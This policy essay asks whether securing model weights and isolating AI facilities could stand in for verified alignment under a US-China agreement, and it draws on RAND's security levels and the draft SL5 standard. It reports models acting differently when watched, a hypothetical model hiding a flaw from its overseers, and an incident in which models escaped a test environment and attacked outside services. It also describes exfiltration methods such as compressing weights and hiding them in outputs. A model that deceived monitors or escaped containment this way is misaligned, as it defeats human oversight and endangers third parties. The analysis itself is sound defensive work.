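# Weight security and containment as conditions for international permission to develop AI

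## The proposal and the argument for it

An international agreement on advanced AI has to specify what a developer must do before it may train and run the most capable models. It can require the developer to show that the model has safe aims, or it can set conditions on the model's surroundings: how well the developer guards the file that holds the model, how isolated the building is from outside networks, and who may use the model and for what. Substitution means granting permission based on the surroundings, which other states might be able to check, instead of requiring proof that the model's aims are safe.

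The United States and China are the states that matter most here, and they have only begun to talk. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that their heads of state agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the two governments continue to compete over chips, military uses and talent while they talk, which leaves any discussion of safety open to suspicion about intent, access and relative advantage. Two such states might nevertheless agree that some frontier development should go ahead. If each had a laboratory with a new model, each would want to know that the other's model was safe, but neither could show that its own was.

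A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does what its developers reward. Anyone with enough chips and a copy of the weights, including a thief, can run the model. A misaligned model pursues aims, or accepts means, that its developers did not intend. It need not be hostile, since training rewards behaviour and may leave a model with a goal that earned rewards but that nobody asked for.

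*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. A state can do some of this alone, with satellites and spies. But satellites can only locate a data centre, and the inspected state has to cooperate for others to learn what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues call the inspected state the Prover and the inspecting state the Verifier. In an agreement between rivals, each state is usually both.

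### Why one state cannot check another's model

Developers cannot yet establish that their own models are aligned. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Developers instead have partial checks, which AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides into audits of a model's propensities before release, monitoring while people use it, and investigation after something goes wrong. All of these checks are harder to carry out when the examiner works for a rival government.

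Tests are the obvious place to start, but a test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the institute's finding that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. An inspection by a foreign delegation would be an unusually conspicuous test. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer used to offer another way to check them, but Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, and written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide.

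Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe more general weaknesses of tests in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their review of treaty proposals. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's results considerably, and no tester can foresee every situation in which a model might do harm. They quote the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot act as a certificate of safety. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. A failed test can therefore give states some evidence that a weak model is safe, provided that the model did not hide its ability. Tests help little with a model known to be capable, where the open question is what it would do with its abilities.

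Testing also depends on how much access the examiner has. An examiner with black-box access can put questions to the model and read the answers, as any customer can. Deeper tests need grey-box or white-box access, which at its fullest includes the weights themselves, a view of the model's internal activity as it runs, and the freedom to train it further. No state will give a rival's inspectors that much access, since it comes close to handing over the model. Scholefield and colleagues, citing work by Marta Ziosi and others, write that a national safety institute may be able to run tests that need deep access only on models built in its own jurisdiction, so institutes would have to recognise each other's results. That may be enough among allies, but between rivals it means that each government must accept a report on a dangerous model from an arm of the government it distrusts.

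The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a Washington think tank, raises a doubt that goes further. Its report on automated AI research lists rules that a verification system might one day enforce in a data centre, such as letting operators run finished models but not train new ones. One of the hardest rules on the list would allow a certain kind of training only if it aims to make the model better aligned, and IFP notes that this may be impossible to verify in principle. This point is about the purpose of a training run and does not settle whether anyone could verify a finished model's alignment, but it suggests that the difficulty may remain even after good tests are developed.

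### Security, containment, scope and alignment

Suppose a laboratory has a dangerous model that is very good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. The developers do not know whether training has given it aims they did not intend.

Security is meant to keep outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants a copy, away from the model. It includes guards, encryption, vetted staff and a short list of people with access to the weights. In a report, the think tank RAND grades security in five levels, according to the attacker each level should stop. Irregular, a company that worked on the report, describes it on its page *Securing AI Model Weights*.

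Containment is meant to stop the model itself from reaching the outside. While working on a task inside the laboratory, a model could find a flaw in the laboratory's systems and use it to reach the internet, where it could attack another company's servers or leave a copy of its own weights. IFP describes a similar incident in July 2026, when several unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of an internal test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face.

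Security and containment use much of the same equipment, which is perhaps why people confuse them, but a laboratory can have either without the other. A model in a heavily guarded vault is not contained if it has an open connection to the internet. A computer with no network connection can contain a model well enough even in an unlocked office, where someone could steal the disk.

Next, a staff member with a valid login asks the model for a working attack on a power company's control system, and gets one. No one has stolen the weights and the model has not escaped, but the laboratory lacked a limit on deployment scope, meaning a rule on who may use the model, for what, with which tools and connections, and at what scale. Such a rule can also cover uses that look harmless individually, such as setting thousands of copies to work on designing the next model.

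Finally, the laboratory asks the model to review its security software. The model finds a serious flaw but conceals it and reports that all is well. The weights are still secure, the model has no outside connection, and the task was authorised. The failure lies in the model's aims, which are the subject of alignment.

The term "containment conditions" covers requirements on security, isolation and scope, which all concern the model's surroundings, whereas an alignment condition concerns the model's aims. The two kinds of condition are not fully independent. Scholefield and colleagues note that attackers who obtain a model's components can remove its safety filters and train it further, so a model that was aligned in the laboratory may not stay aligned after it is stolen. An agreement that required alignment and ignored security would therefore provide little protection. It is harder to say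 whether an agreement can require security and ignore alignment.

### The argument in five premises

Pieces of an argument for the substitution appear in several proposals. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. If states that distrust each other are to permit development, the permission must rest on a condition that the other parties can check.
2. Other parties cannot now check in this way that a model is aligned.
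3. They can check in this way that a developer meets containment conditions.
4. While those conditions hold, a misaligned model can do only limited harm.
5. The harm that remains is worth accepting, given the alternatives.

If all five premises are true, states have good reason to permit development under containment conditions without first demanding proof of alignment. The form of the argument is sound enough, but there are problems with the premises. Some of these problems become clear when one asks what each premise must mean for the conclusion to follow.

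Premise 1 is a claim about politics. Harack and colleagues defend something close to it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Verification can make cooperation possible. Their example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after negotiators found new ways to verify missiles. But they write only that the feasibility of an agreement can hinge on verification, which is weaker than the "must" in Premise 1. A state that feared its own misaligned model would have a reason to be careful even if nobody checked. According to IFP, though, when each side adds to a shared risk and stands to gain power by ignoring it, each may be tempted to claim falsely that it is managing the risk. Premise 1 is strongest where that temptation is strong, as it seems to be in a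 race for the most capable models.

Premises 2 and 3 both use the word "check", and the argument works only if containment meets a single standard of checking that alignment does not. If checking means proof, nobody can check either alignment or the security of a large computing facility. If it means reasonable confidence after a good inspection, containment may pass, but then the question is how far short of that standard the best alignment tests fall.

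There is a decent reason to think that such a standard exists. Chips, walls and cables are physical, and Harack and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to place under verifiable control than AI's other inputs, data and algorithms. Scholefield and colleagues also report the view of Merlin Stein and others that audits of security and management are less likely than model audits to need access to sensitive information, and that other high-risk industries have more established ways of doing them. However, Stein and others had in mind private auditors under public oversight, and a country hosting a rival's inspectors would have more to hide.

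However, Brundage and colleagues (2026) find that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify the regulation of computations in data centres if they tried today, but could after five years of serious effort. This applies to limits on scope, because a limit on what a model may do is a rule about computations. An inspector may be able to see that a building has no outside line without knowing what the staff inside are asking the model to do. Even a perfect inspection covers only the building inspected. IFP observes that technical verification works only if each party is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres, and it looks to intelligence agencies to provide that confidence. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for the isolation of a declared facility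 than for limits on use, and in either case it depends on information from outside the facility.

Premise 3 also conflicts with premise 4. Security means keeping outsiders away from the model, and foreign inspectors are outsiders. Harack and colleagues write that the openness that would demonstrate compliance is believed to make a state less secure, and they treat this tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. The tighter the protection premise 4 calls for, the more reluctant the host will be to let anyone confirm it.

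The argument depends most on premise 4. An alignment condition would address the danger at its source. Without one, containment has to work whatever the model turns out to be like, and how well it works depends on what the model can do. Containment that is enough for one year's model may fail against the next year's, so the premise can be tested only for a specified level of capability. Permitted outputs also matter. A laboratory keeps a model in order to use its work, and a model allowed to provide software or advice can affect the outside world through them, however secure the containment is.

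Premise 5 is a comparison, so its truth depends on the alternatives considered. Fairly modest containment looks attractive compared with an unregulated race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous AI advances, and containment has to meet a higher standard when compared with that proposal.

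Much of this difficulty disappears if containment is one requirement among several. Adding a security condition to an alignment condition requires showing only that security reduces the harm somewhat and that the burden is reasonable. Premise 2 is no longer needed, and premise 4 becomes a weaker claim that hardly anyone would dispute. This distinction matters when reading the existing proposals, because support for strong weight security is common and is easily mistaken for support for replacing the alignment condition with a security condition.

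### Who proposes something close to this

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is the closest proposal to a worked-out system of conditional permission. It starts with a threshold of compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute serves as a first filter because it tends to rise with capability and because the chips are traceable. The proposals in their review set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice to national AI safety institutes. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance. The governance audit would cover how they manage risk and whether their staff take safety seriously.

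The audits of security and governance, which accredited private firms could do, carry less weight than those of the model. The model audits include tests by public bodies with grey-box or white-box access, at intervals during development. The institutes must be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse. If they find the risk unacceptable, states must ensure that development is paused. Existential Risk Observatory, to which two of the paper's authors belong, also summarises the treaty as a proposal to pause AI when the institutes judge its risks unacceptable.

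The treaty therefore requires security in addition to evidence about the model. If security could replace that evidence, the laboratory with the dangerous model could continue as long as it secured the weights well and gave the model no outside connection. Under the treaty, the laboratory must pause if the institutes judge the risk unacceptable. The institutes may still count its security in its favour, because developers can submit a safety case, a structured argument from several kinds of evidence that the risk stays below a set level. The reason Scholefield and colleagues give for security audits also counts against replacing evidence with security. They worry about attackers who break in and alter the model, and do not offer the audits as a defence against the model itself.

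The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, however, has the weakness that makes the substitution tempting. Its decisive test is the one that rivals are least able to run on each other's models, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot give full confidence. Some proposals in their review avoid this problem by permitting development above a second, higher threshold only in a single international laboratory. Tolga Bilge would set that threshold at 10^23 operations, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set it at 10^24. Members of a jointly run laboratory would need to inspect each other much less, but they would have to give up their national projects at that level. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their own rules.

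IFP writes from the perspective of American policy, and its report contains most of the parts of the substitution but does not combine them. In Recommendation 19, IFP asks defence, intelligence and standards bodies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights, particularly at the two highest of RAND's security levels, and to build a prototype cluster in a government facility. IFP cites RAND's estimate of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. The main purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from stealing the weights of a model that could automate AI research, and the recommendation is in a chapter on extending the American lead. A second benefit, closer to containment, is that developers could test future models in such a cluster with less risk of escape.

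Recommendation 22, on China, would have the two governments use their dialogue to draw up common guidelines for the risks of rapid capability growth. They would also begin to discuss which verification technologies to use and whether auditing should be bilateral or left to a third party. IFP does not connect this with the secure cluster, and it never proposes that a laboratory should earn another state's consent to continue by meeting a given security level. Its example triggers for slowing research include a developer's own misalignment tests and the harm done in misalignment incidents, so a model's behaviour could still be a reason to stop.

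In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the law and security journal *Just Security*, Martin and Kelly (2026) hold that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. This claim is similar to premise 3 but broader, because it covers the whole process and not only the facility. It does not address premise 4, because a developer could comply with every auditable limit on its process and still not know what its model would do within those limits.

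## Weight protection levels

Weight security is the only one of the three containment conditions with a ready-made scale. RAND (2024) developed it after interviewing 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. RAND focused on the weights because a thief who has them can skip the computing, data and research that went into making them. To run the model, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND estimated that running models of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because the files run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice.

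The attackers by which RAND defines its levels fall into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and RAND describes each class by the people, time and money behind a comparable operation. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions, which come to this:

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Comparable operation |
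|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
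| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion |

According to RAND, a system at SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates, and one at SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. For SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most of those agencies' top-priority operations. The level an agreement needs depends on whom the parties want to keep out. SL3 might be enough if they are worried about criminals. But the United States and China both have highly capable intelligence services, and a rival's most advanced model is the kind of target that would warrant a top-priority operation. In an agreement between those two countries, only SL5 would address this threat, although SL4 would still make theft harder.

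To decide what each level should contain, RAND compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a known flaw in software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, reading the signals that leak from a running machine, or finding a second copy of the weights on a less protected computer. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The list also includes armed break-in and military takeover. RAND found real-world uses of the vast majority of the 38 methods. The experts then scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. They rated eight as likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, and a company that thinks only about criminals may never have considered those eight.

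Each level adds measures to the one below. SL1 amounts to sound office practice, such as regular software updates and multi-factor authentication. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights on servers and off personal devices, and logs every sensitive interaction with them. SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders. Authorised staff can use the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and the developer needs two independent layers of security so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. From SL4 the developer no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and uses confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip even while the chip is processing it. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use, everyone who enters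 is supervised, and protection must match that of highly classified government information. These measures slow research, and the experts argued most about the ones at SL4 and SL5 that would slow it most.

### A level is a claim about an attack

RAND calls the list of measures for a level its benchmark. Meeting the benchmark does not establish that a laboratory has reached the level. SL4, for example, refers to what would happen if a state agency tried to steal the laboratory's weights. A laboratory could have all the equipment and procedures on the SL4 list and the agency could still succeed. RAND describes the measures as an estimated minimum and the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

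Weights are hard to protect partly because the attack routes are largely independent of each other. Excellent encryption does not protect against a bribed engineer, and RAND gives the example of an otherwise comprehensively secured system with a less secure copy of the weights somewhere. The list also reflects only known attacks. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they were aware of had never become public, so estimates based only on publicly known attacks will understate what states can do.

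RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, but the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, and one success is enough because the thief needs only one copy of the weights. For illustration, if a laboratory defeated 95 per cent of the operations against it and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If it defeated 99 per cent, the chance would still be about 18 per cent. RAND estimates that the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4-class operations a year, presumably spread over many targets.

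Attackers also improve. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND study's lead author, Nevo, predicts that AI models will increasingly empower less well-resourced attackers. RAND describes its attackers by staff and money, and ten people with a million dollars will probably be able to do more once they have capable models to help them. A laboratory could therefore drop a level even if it kept all its security measures in place.

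Experts also disagree about what the upper levels require. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are a reasonable compromise between these views. A treaty that copied the lists would make this compromise legally binding even though the disagreement remains unresolved.

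The benchmarks are still useful. RAND suggests using them to see whether a developer falls consistently short of what experts expect, and a laboratory that lacks much of the SL3 list is very probably not at SL3. Having everything on the list is much weaker evidence that a laboratory is at SL3. This is a problem for premise 3, that other states can check containment, because they can check the list most easily, but premise 4 depends on the claim that the weights will stay where they are. An attempted theft by a hired team comes closer to testing that claim, and RAND's benchmarks include outside testing from SL2 upwards, with increasing rigour. But if a team of ten fails to get in, that is not much evidence that a state would also fail if it assigned a thousand people for several years.

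The levels also offer little protection against a developer's own government. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A host state may not need to steal the weights, since it can pass a law or send soldiers. A weight-security condition between the United States and China would therefore limit what each could take from the other and what third parties could take from either, but it would do little to restrict what each government does with the models on its own territory.

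### The SL5 Standard

SL5 so far exists only as a design. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, formed in March 2025 to find out what achieving it would take. A year later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gave a first answer, labelled version 0.1. Its contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, although according to the acknowledgements, contributing does not amount to endorsement.

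The draft adopts RAND's strongest attacker, the operation with a thousand experts and up to a billion dollars. The draft's main use case is a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to get more of a model's value from internal research than from customers. This makes security easier in one respect, because a developer that uses its model mainly in-house can disconnect it from the internet. RAND had assumed that developers need to keep their models online, which makes them hard to isolate.

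The draft covers the weights, research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which a rival could use as training material. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and sets out only what SL5 adds or changes. Version 0.1 concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It leaves many other necessary controls to later versions, so a laboratory that met every requirement in it would still not be at SL5.

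The requirements cover network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. The network has no connection to outside networks, and the weights sit in enclaves within it that limit how much data can leave. Buildings follow the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against stray signals and double-door entries that stop one person from slipping in behind another. The chips must protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Current products do not meet this requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Staff are divided into five tiers by what they can access, and those with more access face deeper vetting and closer monitoring. Two people must approve critical operations on a protected model. Developers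 must assess their suppliers continuously, test components for tampering, and hold all incoming data in a staging area until software and human reviewers have screened it.

The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. It is uncertain whether they will be, partly because Thiergart and colleagues leave three questions open. Private employers may not be able to vet staff well enough without government help or new legal powers. Reliable detection of poisoned or manipulative data is an unsolved research problem, and the draft requires developers to invest in it without assuming a breakthrough. Encrypted links between distant sites may not withstand attack by a determined state. If they don't, staff will have to carry large transfers on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites.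 The draft also counts misaligned models among the threats, but has no measures specific to them yet.

An agreement that required SL5 now would in effect halt development, because nobody could comply for at least a year or two. Requiring only SL3 would let development continue, but either party could probably steal the other's weights. SL4 is the obvious compromise. It would protect against most of a foreign agency's routine operations, but perhaps not against a determined effort by a government that had decided it must have the model.

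### What laboratories have and what laws require

It is hard to say precisely how well laboratories protect their weights today, though many publish their intentions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers and treats weight security as one of their common elements. But developers only commit to protecting the weights in these policies, which don't measure how well they do it. Brundage and colleagues, as noted, found that outsiders have no reliable way to judge such claims.

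Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers might already follow the kinds of practices that the lower levels require. Anyone who depends on commercial chips cannot reach SL5, the highest level, because of the gaps that Thiergart and colleagues describe in those chips. For the levels in between, the main evidence is developers' own statements about their security.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability, and the incident was not a theft of weights. But a human intruder might have been able to move through the internal network using the same weakness, and SL3 already assumes that an attacker may start on the inside.

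Less information is available about Chinese companies. None of the twelve policies in METR's comparison comes from a Chinese company, so there is no comparable set of promises to examine. Anyone can download some of the best-known Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so security levels don't apply to their weights. If a Chinese laboratory kept its best model private, the parties to an agreement would have to establish that laboratory's security level from very little information.

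Lawmakers have mostly asked developers to describe their security, and have said less about how strong it must be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety frameworks. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028, which may show whether developers follow their frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers name the attackers they are defending against. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, a requirement that corresponds roughly to SL3. OpenAI now wants governments to require developers to secure the systems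 they control.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would go further. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels are modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that US health authorities set for work with pathogens. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners based inside the companies would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards fit each model's risk and protect it from theft.

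RAND grades attackers, and says that its levels do not by themselves imply what security any particular model needs. The proposed hazard scale would grade models. An agreement that makes permission depend on security needs both, because its central rule has to set how capable an attacker developers must guard against at each level of model danger. The comparison with pathogens is imperfect, because a laboratory generally knows which microbe it will work with before it chooses a room, whereas a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. The developer would have to protect a new model as if it had the most dangerous capabilities plausible until tests showed otherwise. The proposal would give full access to American federal examiners, and admitting Chinese examiners would be a much larger step.

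### Published weights, copied outputs and leaked know-how

Weight security protects a file, and what that is worth depends on whether a rival can get the same capability some other way.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain them, and RAND writes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. The same is true after a leak, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A weight-security condition can only work before the weights become public, so it has to include a rule about which models a developer may publish. In Britain, the parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in current regulation.

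Published models also reduce the value of guarding the others. If a model that anyone can download does nearly everything a secret one can, stealing the secret one adds little harm. The EU code accordingly exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. Security therefore protects a lead over the best published model, and any state can shorten that lead by letting its developers publish. If American laboratories spent heavily to reach SL4 and a Chinese company released an equally capable model six months later, the spending would have protected their lead for only about six months.

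A rival can also copy a model's behaviour without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget. They attribute this partly to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models. But DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The case is decent evidence that distillation is useful, but it does not establish that DeepSeek depended on a protected American model.

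RAND counts distillation among its 38 forms of attack, and its benchmarks include some defences, such as a limit at SL3 on how much anyone can use the model with the same credentials. A determined rival could open more accounts, and the experts were unsure how well these defences work. When a developer sells access to the public, customers can get the outputs without breaking into anything, so distillation remains possible even if the weights are perfectly protected. The developer can prevent it only by restricting who may use the model, which limits deployment scope. Weight security is more useful for a model that stays in-house, provided that the developer also guards the outputs, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

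Know-how is even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. But an insight may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in a workshop for the study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

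The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Most come from the earlier list for weights, but six are new, including approaching former employees, drawing people out in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human intelligence. They judged several methods, such as using exposed credentials or tricking staff, to be feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

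Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for insights, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker and add to the measures for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, meaning that few people know the whole of any important method. The two lowest levels are close to normal good practice. The top two may involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these two levels to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent levels for weights. A laboratory could reasonably decide to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2, and many probably would if an agreement set conditions for weights alone.

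How much a leaked insight matters depends on who receives it. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while an insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though they can keep using it in later generations of models. Criminals and terrorists mostly lack those resources, so weight security closes their most direct route to a frontier model that its developer has not released. The United States and China have the resources. Either could learn the other's methods through conversation and build an equally dangerous model without taking any weights or breaching a condition that covered only weights.

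## Isolated facilities

Isolating a laboratory makes it difficult to get model weights out of the building, both for a thief who has broken into its computers and for a model trying to copy itself elsewhere.

### Rooms, networks and enclaves

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires every machine that can access protected information, and every desk from which staff use such a machine, to be in a Red Zone. A Red Zone is a closed shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Soundproofing prevents eavesdropping, shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power conditioning prevents anyone from working out what the computers are doing by measuring the current. All equipment uses wired connections, and staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

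The network is air-gapped, meaning it has no outside connection. It can still cover several sites, including an office in another city, because the draft allows encrypted lines between them. Because these lines cross ground that the developer does not control, each needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. This kind of air gap depends partly on encryption, and a stricter agreement could require a single site.

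The weight enclaves are inside the network. Any work that needs direct access to the weights happens in an enclave, including training, running the model and studying its internal activity. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network link may run directly between enclaves. The computers in an enclave run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This severely restricts researchers, who usually work by trying things out, so the draft places experiments, including those that the model designs, on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

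Even with signed code, an attacker who controls the computer hosting the AI chips might run approved operations in an unapproved order and so extract data that no single operation would reveal. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current chips lack a defence against it. They suggest using chips that accept only approved sequences, or larger blocks of code that have been checked as a whole.

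Only staff with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks that hold the model have their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding also guards against the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying a computer's stray emissions.

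### A cap on outgoing data

Staff outside an enclave need the model's answers, so some data has to leave. The draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Unlike an alarm, the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that, whatever the method.

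The time a theft takes is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (2 × 10^12 bytes) and outgoing data is capped at 10 kilobytes (10^4 bytes) a second. A thief using all of the outgoing capacity would need 2 × 10^8 seconds, or about 6.3 years, and by then the model would be long out of date. Compressing the weights tenfold first would reduce the time to about 7.6 months.

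The same cap also limits legitimate use. Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text of roughly 4 bytes each, so 10 kilobytes a second is about 2,500 tokens a second, enough to keep several hundred people reading continuously. If the developer offers the model to the public and sends out a million tokens a second, the line must carry 4 megabytes a second, and an amount of data equal to the size of the weights leaves in about six days.

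| Compression of the weights (illustrative) | Capped enclave, 10 kilobytes a second | Public service, 4 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 years | 5.8 days |
| 10 times | 7.6 months | 14 hours |
| 100 times | 23 days | 1.4 hours |

A cap can therefore protect a model that a small research staff uses in-house, but it does little for a model that serves the public. Thiergart and colleagues state that the weights must be much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and that developers need other controls where they are not. The draft sets no figure for the cap and leaves developers to choose one based on the model's size and the threat they expect. An agreement that copied the draft would still have to settle this number, which matters most.

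The last row of the table is plausible. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model quick to run, while a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. They compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, about sixteenfold and then repaired it with further training on a billion tokens, around 0.01 per cent of the data its developers had used. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6 per cent. Larger models seemed easier to compress, and the results suggested that a factor of more than 100 might be possible for one with 70 billion parameters. They did not restore a model of that size, so the higher figure is an extrapolation, though a careful treaty negotiator would probably assume it anyway.

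In practice, a thief can rarely use a connection's full bandwidth. Brown and colleagues model an attacker who has broken into a public service, opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. If the hidden data made up 1 per cent of the output in the illustration, stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 19 months instead of six days. Compressing the weights a hundredfold would reduce the time to six days again.

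Slowing a theft also gives the defender more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues put the chance of completing a theft that takes T days at (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of discovery. If p is 1 per cent, again for illustration, a thief who needs 7.6 months succeeds about one time in ten, and one who needs 23 days succeeds about four times in five. A cap that looks generous on its own may therefore be adequate with good monitoring, and a strict cap still offers some protection where monitoring is poor.

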